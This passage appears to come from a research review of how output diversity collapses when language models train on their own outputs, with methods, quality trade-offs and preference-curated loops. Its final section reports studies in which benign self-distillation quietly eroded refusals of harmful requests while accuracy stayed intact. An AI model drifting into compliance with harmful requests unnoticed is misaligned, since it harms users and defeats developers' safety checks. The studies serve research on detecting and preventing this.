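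It is less clear that variety among the generators caused the gain. Without trained critics, the separately trained generators reached 56.6% with Phi-3 and 19.0% with Mistral after one round, no better than a single trained model. Subramaniam and colleagues did not report this ablation over five rounds, when differences between the generators would have had more time to affect the results. The method also requires training six sets of weights instead of one.

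Simpler ways of making the answers differ did not work as well. Over the rounds, a single trained model sampled at temperature 2 was less accurate than the group. With Llama-3-8B, giving each copy a role label produced 50.8% accuracy, about the same as debate without finetuning (51.6%), while one round of Multiagent Finetuning reached 57.4%.

### What the diversity measurements cover

Subramaniam and colleagues measured variety between the models in four ways. The average embedding distance between the models' answers stayed roughly level over the rounds, whereas it fell sharply with a single trained model. The share of models whose answer differed from the majority's held steady. The KL divergence between the models' answers stayed higher than in the single-model loop. The probability each critic assigned to the other critics' answers kept falling.

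These results are good evidence that the models did not all become the same, but some of the measures would also rise for undesirable reasons. Answers that disagree with the majority include wrong ones. A critic can assign low probability to other critics' text because its own range of outputs has narrowed, even if theirs has not widened. None of the measures shows how many solution methods an individual generator kept.

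The paper's own mathematical model predicts that individual members narrow. In it, each language model has a fixed amount of skill, divided among three topics. In every round, each topic's share s becomes s(1 + s), and the shares are then rescaled to sum to one, so a small lead keeps growing. If a model starts with 40% of its skill in one topic and 30% in each of the others, the leading topic has 56% after five rounds and 89% after ten.

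Subramaniam and colleagues argue that different models will specialize in different topics by chance, which keeps the group diverse. But if each of three models is equally likely to settle on any of three topics, independently of the others, they will cover all three only 22% of the time, and 11% of the time they will all settle on the same one.

### One dataset split among up to sixteen models

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West divided 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its share, then wrote continuations of passages from that share. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled the continuations, split them evenly among the models as training text for the next round, and repeated the process for ten rounds. The models kept their weights between rounds, and the prompts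 were always human text.

This experiment varied the diversity across models and measured their perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text. The results show how well the models still predicted human writing, but they don't measure how varied the models' own writing was.

A single model did best at first, but its perplexity soon rose steeply. Sixteen models began with relatively high perplexity and improved over time. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best for both OPT-125M and GPT-2.

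The best number of models grew with the number of rounds. A single model was best for runs of up to three rounds with OPT-125M and up to two with GPT-2. For OPT-125M, the best number was still rising in runs of up to 20 rounds. With models of about 350 million parameters, the best number over ten rounds was sixteen, but Hodel and West tried no more than that, so the true best number could be higher.

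These averages weight early and late rounds equally. Late rounds matter more to a developer who will use only the final models, and larger groups do better in those rounds.

### Why splitting the data helped

Hodel and West suggest that generated text is more useful to a model that did not write it. A model's own outputs mostly repeat what it already predicts, including its mistakes, while another model's outputs may contain information it lacks. More training makes a model worse once its training text is further from real text than the model is. A model in a large group then has a second advantage, because it trains on less of this text.

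Several control experiments fit this explanation:

- Two identical models, each trained on all the data, did no better than one, so adding models is not enough by itself.
- Giving a single model less text in each round did not prevent its decline, so the smaller training sets in large groups cannot be the whole cause.
- A new copy of OPT-125M learned about equally well from the text of one model and the text of sixteen, so the larger group's text was not simply better.
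- OPT-125M paired with GPT-2 had lower perplexity than OPT-125M paired with a copy of itself, and the same was true of GPT-2.

However, Hodel and West measure variety by the number of models and do not check how different the models remain. After the first round, every model trains on a random sample of the same pool, which should make the models more alike.

One of their graphs does show signs of narrowing. It plots the perplexities that all the models in a group assign to passages from the original training text. Larger groups had a wider spread of perplexities, but the spread shrank between the first and last rounds in every group. The graph still measures only how well the models predict human text, so it cannot show whether their outputs covered fewer topics.

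### Human text and temperature in the same loop

Hodel and West also tested human text and temperature with OPT-125M, so theirs is one of the few studies to compare several remedies in the same loop. They report these comparisons as graphs.

In one variation, original Wikipedia text replaced 10% of the generated text in every round. This lowered perplexity at each group size, but most with a single model, which reduced the advantage of a larger group. The best number of models hardly changed, and Hodel and West conclude that splitting the data had the larger effect.

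The benefit differs partly because the amount of text differs. Ten percent of the training text is about 80,000 tokens for a single model but only 5,000 for each of sixteen models.

The same share of human text had a much larger effect in Srivastava's GPT-2 loop. Hodel and West's models already receive human prompts in every round, so additional human text may have less to correct. Adding models may therefore not help more than adding human text in loops where models see less human writing.

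Temperature mattered less. The main experiment used beam search, which tracks several likely continuations and outputs the most probable one without random sampling. Switching to sampling at a temperature of 0.5 made almost no difference at any group size. A temperature of 1 slightly helped a single model and slightly hurt larger groups.

At a temperature of 2, perplexity rose sharply in the early rounds. A single model later recovered, but a group of sixteen did not. Each of the sixteen trains on only about 50,000 tokens per round, so it may be less able to average out the errors that a high temperature introduces. The benefits of extra models and a high temperature therefore do not simply add up, at least in models this small.

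### When weak models copy strong ones

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for tuning training settings, such as the learning rate, during training. Several models train in parallel with different settings. From time to time, a weak model copies the weights and settings of a stronger one and then changes the settings at random. At the end, the developers keep the model with the highest score. Jaderberg and colleagues call the process "inherently greedy", and it is designed to produce one good model rather than a varied group.

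Copying can reduce variety even when the model to copy is chosen at random. A group of eight models contains 28 pairs. Each time one model copies another, one pair becomes identical, so the chance that two members descend from different starting models falls by an average of 1/28 of its current value. After 82 copies, that chance is about 5% of what it was at the start. The loss is faster when only the best models are copied, because a model with a rare but useful method disappears if its overall score is low. Two models can become different again after a copy, but they start from the same weights.

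In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied the strict form to reinforcement learning on checked answers, training eight Qwen3.5-4B models on logic puzzles. A model in the bottom quarter copied a stronger one only if it was far behind the leader. If the gap was moderate, it changed only its settings. Xu and colleagues say they chose this rule because replacing weights too often reduces the group's diversity.

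Their eight-member run still had 82 replacements, as in the example. Some of these could copy earlier checkpoints, which can bring back an older line of models. The table gives test accuracy near the end of training. The "best" and "worst" models have the highest and lowest scores on separate validation puzzles.

| Training | Good settings, average | Good settings, best | Good settings, worst | Poor settings, average |
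|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent models | 75.4 | 78.0 | 73.0 | 40.9 |
| Copying, settings unchanged | 77.7 | 77.8 | 77.5 | 70.1 |
| Copying and changing settings | 77.6 | 78.1 | 77.0 | 76.4 |

Population-based training rescued runs that began with poor settings. In runs that began with good settings, it raised the average score but barely improved the best model. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models, which was 5.0 points without copying, 0.2 with copying alone, and 1.1 when the settings changed too. Similar scores do not prove that the models learned similar solutions, because two models can both reach 77% by solving different puzzles.

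Xu and colleagues did not measure output diversity. In a larger run with sixteen models, accuracy tended to rise as token entropy fell (rank correlation −0.71). If the most accurate models also have the lowest entropy, copying them will spread low entropy through the group. Choosing models by pass@k instead of accuracy might protect useful alternatives, but Xu and colleagues did not try this in the experiment. Strict population-based training also appears to be untested on repeated rejection sampling or self-distillation.

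### Copying inside self-play

*PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway et al., 2026) uses a related method in self-play, with four "teachers" that write short programming problems and four "students" that solve them. A teacher's reward rises as its student fails more often, but is zero if every attempt fails. Every ten steps, altered or blended copies of strong models replace the weakest quarter of each group. All the models keep the same training settings, so this is not strictly population-based training.

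The baseline was a single model that wrote and solved its own problems. Within 100 steps, it was producing programs as trivial as multiplying a number by three, and its token entropy fell close to zero. Over 200 steps, the four teachers' programs became longer and more complex and kept filling new cells in a grid of 4,096 program types. However, four teachers write four times as many problems as one model, which accounts for some of the wider coverage.

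One teacher and one student also avoided the collapse, so the copying step was probably not what prevented it. On ten code and maths benchmarks, this teacher averaged 44.9% and the student 45.4%, compared with 44.9% and 45.5% for the larger group and 42.3% for the single model. Castanyer and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mainly from separating the two roles. No run used four teachers and four students without copying, so the effect of copying on variety is unknown.

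### The cost of running a group

The computation needed to train several models depends on how they share data and weights. In Hodel and West's main experiment, sixteen models needed no more training computation than one, because each trained on a sixteenth of the text, but they performed worse in the early rounds. A group combining OPT-125M with GPT-2, each trained on the full dataset, did not have this early disadvantage but took twice as much computation to train.

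Multiagent Finetuning requires a lot of compute even after training. With three generators, three critics and one round of revision, each question requires three answers, three summaries and three revised answers. The experiments with open models used 120 to 240 GB of GPU memory, and inference took between 12 and 24 hours. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest distilling the debate into a single model, which would take much less compute to run. But that model would have to learn the whole group's range of methods, and they did not test whether it could.

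Sharing most of the weights reduces the compute needed to train several models. Castanyer and colleagues gave each model its own small LoRA adapter on top of one frozen 7-billion-parameter model. On the same eight GPUs, 200 steps took 61 hours with one adapter, 80 hours with eight and 110 hours with sixteen.

Xu and colleagues also trained adapters, but they trained each of their eight models on four GPUs for 66 hours, using 2,112 GPU-hours in total. That is eight times the compute of a single run, though a developer who would otherwise run eight trials to find good settings needs little extra.

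## What preserving diversity costs in quality and alignment

Like entropy, other diversity measures can fall either because a model makes fewer mistakes or because it loses good alternatives. A lower score can therefore reflect an improvement, and a technique that keeps the score high may do so by preserving errors.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tried to separate the two in Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. Its developers released the models from each stage of post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into an assistant. Three lines of models start from the same base:

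- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning on checked answers.
- **Instruct** started from Think's fine-tuned model and went through the same three stages, with data from more sources and no written-out reasoning.
- **RL-Zero** skipped the first two stages and used only reinforcement learning.

Each of the 13 models wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks. By average embedding distance, Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity in fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards. Instruct lost 38% of it in fine-tuning, 23% in DPO and 5% in reinforcement learning. The final Think and Instruct models kept 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity, while the RL-Zero models kept 93% on average.

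To estimate how much of this narrowing was quality control, meaning the removal of wrong answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. Narrowing among the correct answers counts as a genuine loss of diversity. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model, and its last column divides the fall in distance among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

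| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Genuine narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

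The paper's text gives somewhat lower shares: 83% for following instructions, 57% to 64% for maths and less than 10% for HumanEval. For MBPP it gives only 38%, which does not match the published scores for either Instruct or Think.

A comparison of program structure also suggests that the narrowing on MBPP is real. On a scale from 0 to 1, the structural difference between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval it was 0.59 in both the base model and Instruct, and 0.53 in Think. The HumanEval result is less reliable because the measure needs at least two correct answers to a problem. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems in 16 attempts each, so its score covers at most 23 problems, probably easy ones.

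### Varied wording, similar meaning

Think's stories were more varied in wording than the base model's but less varied in meaning. From the base model to Think, a length-corrected score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective kinds of story to 2.6. A loop that tracked only distinct word sequences would have recorded a large gain in diversity. This difference between wording and meaning is clearest in open-ended writing. On grade-school maths, Think's wording became less varied too.

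These two measures of meaning use the same embeddings, so they are not independent. Su and colleagues also advise against using average distance. A third measure, which uses a classifier to detect whether two texts contradict each other, hardly changed for stories (1.16 for the base model and 1.12 for Think). The stories may therefore still differ in what happens, even though their embeddings are close together.

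The loss of diversity is harder to justify on questions about values. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, the embedding distance between Think's answers was 78% lower than the base model's. Its answers still contradicted one another according to the classifier, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several views or just inconsistency.

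### What the lost variety was worth

Quality rose much higher as diversity fell. A GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred the stories of both final assistants to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety in stories but won only about half of their comparisons. On grade-school maths, they got 50% to 61% of first attempts right, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. But RL-Zero skipped the stages that teach a model to write good stories, so its low scores can't be attributed to preserved diversity alone.

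On algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both had about 49% accuracy. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and taking the majority answer from 16 attempts raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the variety among correct answers. But majority voting uses only final answers, so the gain could equally come from wrong answers that disagree with each other.

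All of this evidence comes from a single pass through post-training, much of it on other models' text. It is good evidence about which kinds of variety training removes, but it can't show how quickly a self-training loop would remove them.

### Loops filtered by human preference

Stories and opinions have no answer key, so the filter in a loop is often somebody's preference. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what such a filter does over many rounds. In each round, the model generates K outputs, a person picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. If r(x) is the reward, or how much people like output x, the probability of picking x is

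e^r(x) / (e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K)).

For very large K, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r and then renormalizes. After t rounds, the distribution matches the optimum of KL-penalized training with β = 1/t, so ten rounds of picking correspond to a penalty strength of 0.1.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K × Var(e^r)/e^(r_max),

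where r_max is the highest reward available. The more the outputs differ in reward, the larger the guaranteed gain. In the long run the variance shrinks to zero and only outputs with the highest reward remain. Outputs that tie for first place keep their original proportions, as they would under an ideal KL penalty, but an output that people like slightly less eventually disappears.

Suppose half of a model's stories are comic and half are sad. Readers choose between two at a time, and the next model is trained on the stories they choose. When a pair contains one of each, they pick the comic story 75% of the time. A quarter of pairs contain two comic stories and half are mixed, so comic stories make up 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5% of the next training set. If each new model fits its data perfectly, comic stories reach 95% after five rounds and 99.8% after ten, even though readers prefer the sad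 story in a quarter of mixed pairs.

Mixing the original stories into every round stops the decline in diversity but lowers the reward. The table shows the levels at which the example settles. The chance that two stories are of different kinds starts at 50%.

| Original stories in each round | Comic stories | Share of the possible reward gain | Chance that two stories differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
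| 10% | 90% | 80% | 18% |
| 25% | 77% | 54% | 36% |
| 50% | 62% | 24% | 47% |

With 25% original stories, the loop keeps about 70% of the variety but loses nearly half of the possible gain in reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that the reward stays above its starting level and that the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the original data. The divergence bound applies only if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of outputs people choose from, so less than a quarter when they choose among four images.

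They tested the theory over ten rounds with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The reward was a classifier's confidence, used in place of human preferences. When the reward was confidence that an image showed a plane, the output collapsed to planes. When it was confidence in any class, the mix of classes still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two-thirds of the training data was original, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward rose before levelling off.

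Training on original data helps preserve the original mix of outputs, whether or not people want that mix. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested a similar self-training loop on CIFAR-10 with some malicious curation. Adding real images moved the output back towards the real distribution, but a limited number of them did not cancel the attack.

A training loop can also keep variety by changing whose preferences filter its outputs. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proves that alternating between two reward functions can keep probability on the top-scoring outputs of both. In the idealized case where each function rewards only its own top-scoring outputs, the final share of each group matches how often the loop uses that function. In that case, if a reward function favouring sad stories were used in 40% of rounds, about 40% of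 the stories would end up sad.

*The Alignment Game* (2025) proves that when two curators disagree, their loop cannot at once keep the full range of contested content, give both curators equal influence and reach a result that doesn't depend on the first model. If it keeps the full range, either one curator has more influence or the first model's biases persist.

### Regaining variety at equal length

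A model whose outputs have already narrowed can recover some variety with little change in measured quality, at least over one round. Deshpande and colleagues had each model write five-sentence stories, then told it to redraft each one, avoiding repetition. They kept a pair only if the redraft had higher entropy than the first draft, a better score from a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) and almost the same length. The redraft also had to score above the median quality of the first drafts. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the redrafts in the 3,000 pairs with the largest gains in entropy.

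The table gives results before and after training. Higher is better in every row.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Different cities in 100 invented people | 33 → 42 | 31 → 27 |
| Different occupations in 100 invented people | 41 → 49 | 52 → 61 |
| Variety of meaning within stories | 0.852 → 0.858 | 0.850 → 0.856 |
| Variety of four-word sequences in stories | 2.86 → 2.96 | 3.13 → 3.16 |
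| Reward-model score for stories | 0.145 → 0.141 | 0.144 → 0.146 |

According to the paper's text, Llama's quality score rose above its starting level, but the published figures show a small fall. Olmo's score rose slightly, but it fell slightly when Deshpande and colleagues compared its stories only with others of the same length. Overall, quality seems to have barely changed. The evidence is thin, with only 70 stories per model and no human readers.

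Controlling length matters for quality scores as well as diversity scores. The reward model tended to give longer stories lower scores (a correlation of −0.35), so a method that shortens stories can appear to improve both. The selection method without length control raised Llama's quality score to 0.150, but it also favoured shorter stories, which may explain some of the gain.

### Refusals over repeated rounds

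Alignment also covers whether a model refuses harmful requests and tells the truth, and there is little direct evidence on how diversity techniques affect either. A strong KL penalty can lower maths accuracy and DIVE's sample selection hardly changes it, but maths accuracy doesn't measure refusals.

Accuracy can even stay high while refusals disappear. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained two 14-billion-parameter models on their own answers to 20 harmful requests. Both models initially answered all 20 safely. At each update, the teacher was the current model with a harmless cue in its prompt, such as the single word "Excellent".

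Phi-4's rate of compliance with 440 other harmful requests rose from 26% to 94%, and Qwen3's rose from 31% to 97%. Performance on maths and instruction-following stayed intact. The researchers excluded models with more than 5% degenerate outputs, so the damage came before any obvious collapse, and a developer who checked only accuracy and broken text would have missed it.

Those figures come from a version that uses forward KL on text the teacher wrote. With reverse KL on text the student wrote, the same cue raised compliance to only 47–57%. Forward KL often preserves more variety, so this may reflect a conflict between diversity and safety. But the two versions also differ in who wrote the text, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test the two differences separately.

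The models moved away from their starting point mostly in the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal usually begins. A KL penalty averaged over a long answer could easily stay small despite this change. If five tokens in a 500-token answer each have a KL divergence of 2 and the rest have none, the average is only 0.02.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, apply a KL penalty inside the model instead. They identify the internal features that push the model towards refusing, less than 2% of the total. Training then penalizes changes in those features and leaves the others free. They tested this on three small models over 500 steps of self-training. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused before and after training without the penalty.

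| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2% | 72.1% |

These runs used EVOL-RL, which combines majority voting with a reward for novel answers. Encouraging varied reasoning did not prevent the drop in refusals. It may not have contributed to the drop either, because refusals fell by a similar amount under Absolute Zero, a self-play method.

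With the penalty, all three models kept refusing more than 95% of harmful requests and improved at their tasks about as much as without it. Adding a safety reward model instead was less effective at preserving refusals and reduced the gains. In a test on the Llama model, raising the penalty's weight increased refusals of harmful requests, to about 90% at a weight of 0.5 and over 95% at 0.8, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Liu and colleagues give no exact figure for harmless requests at 0.8, saying only that the model refused fewer than 18% of them. The paper lists the weight in its main runs as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, so it is unclear how much the penalty increased refusals of harmless requests in those runs.

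How a model is trained on its own data also affects its safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning, the usual method in rejection-sampling loops, on Absolute Zero's self-generated problems and solutions. The model responded safely 63.5% of the time after reinforcement learning and 52.25% of the time after fine-tuning.

None of these three studies varied temperature, an entropy bonus or the share of human text, so the effect of those remedies on safety over repeated rounds remains unmeasured. The closest evidence on honesty comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who studied a single pass through post-training. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the base model was right 10.0% of the time, Instruct 8.1% and Think 8.6%. The RL-Zero models, which kept nearly all their diversity on these questions, scored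 between 9.7% and 12.2%. The gaps are small, but the more varied models were at least as truthful as the less varied ones on this test.
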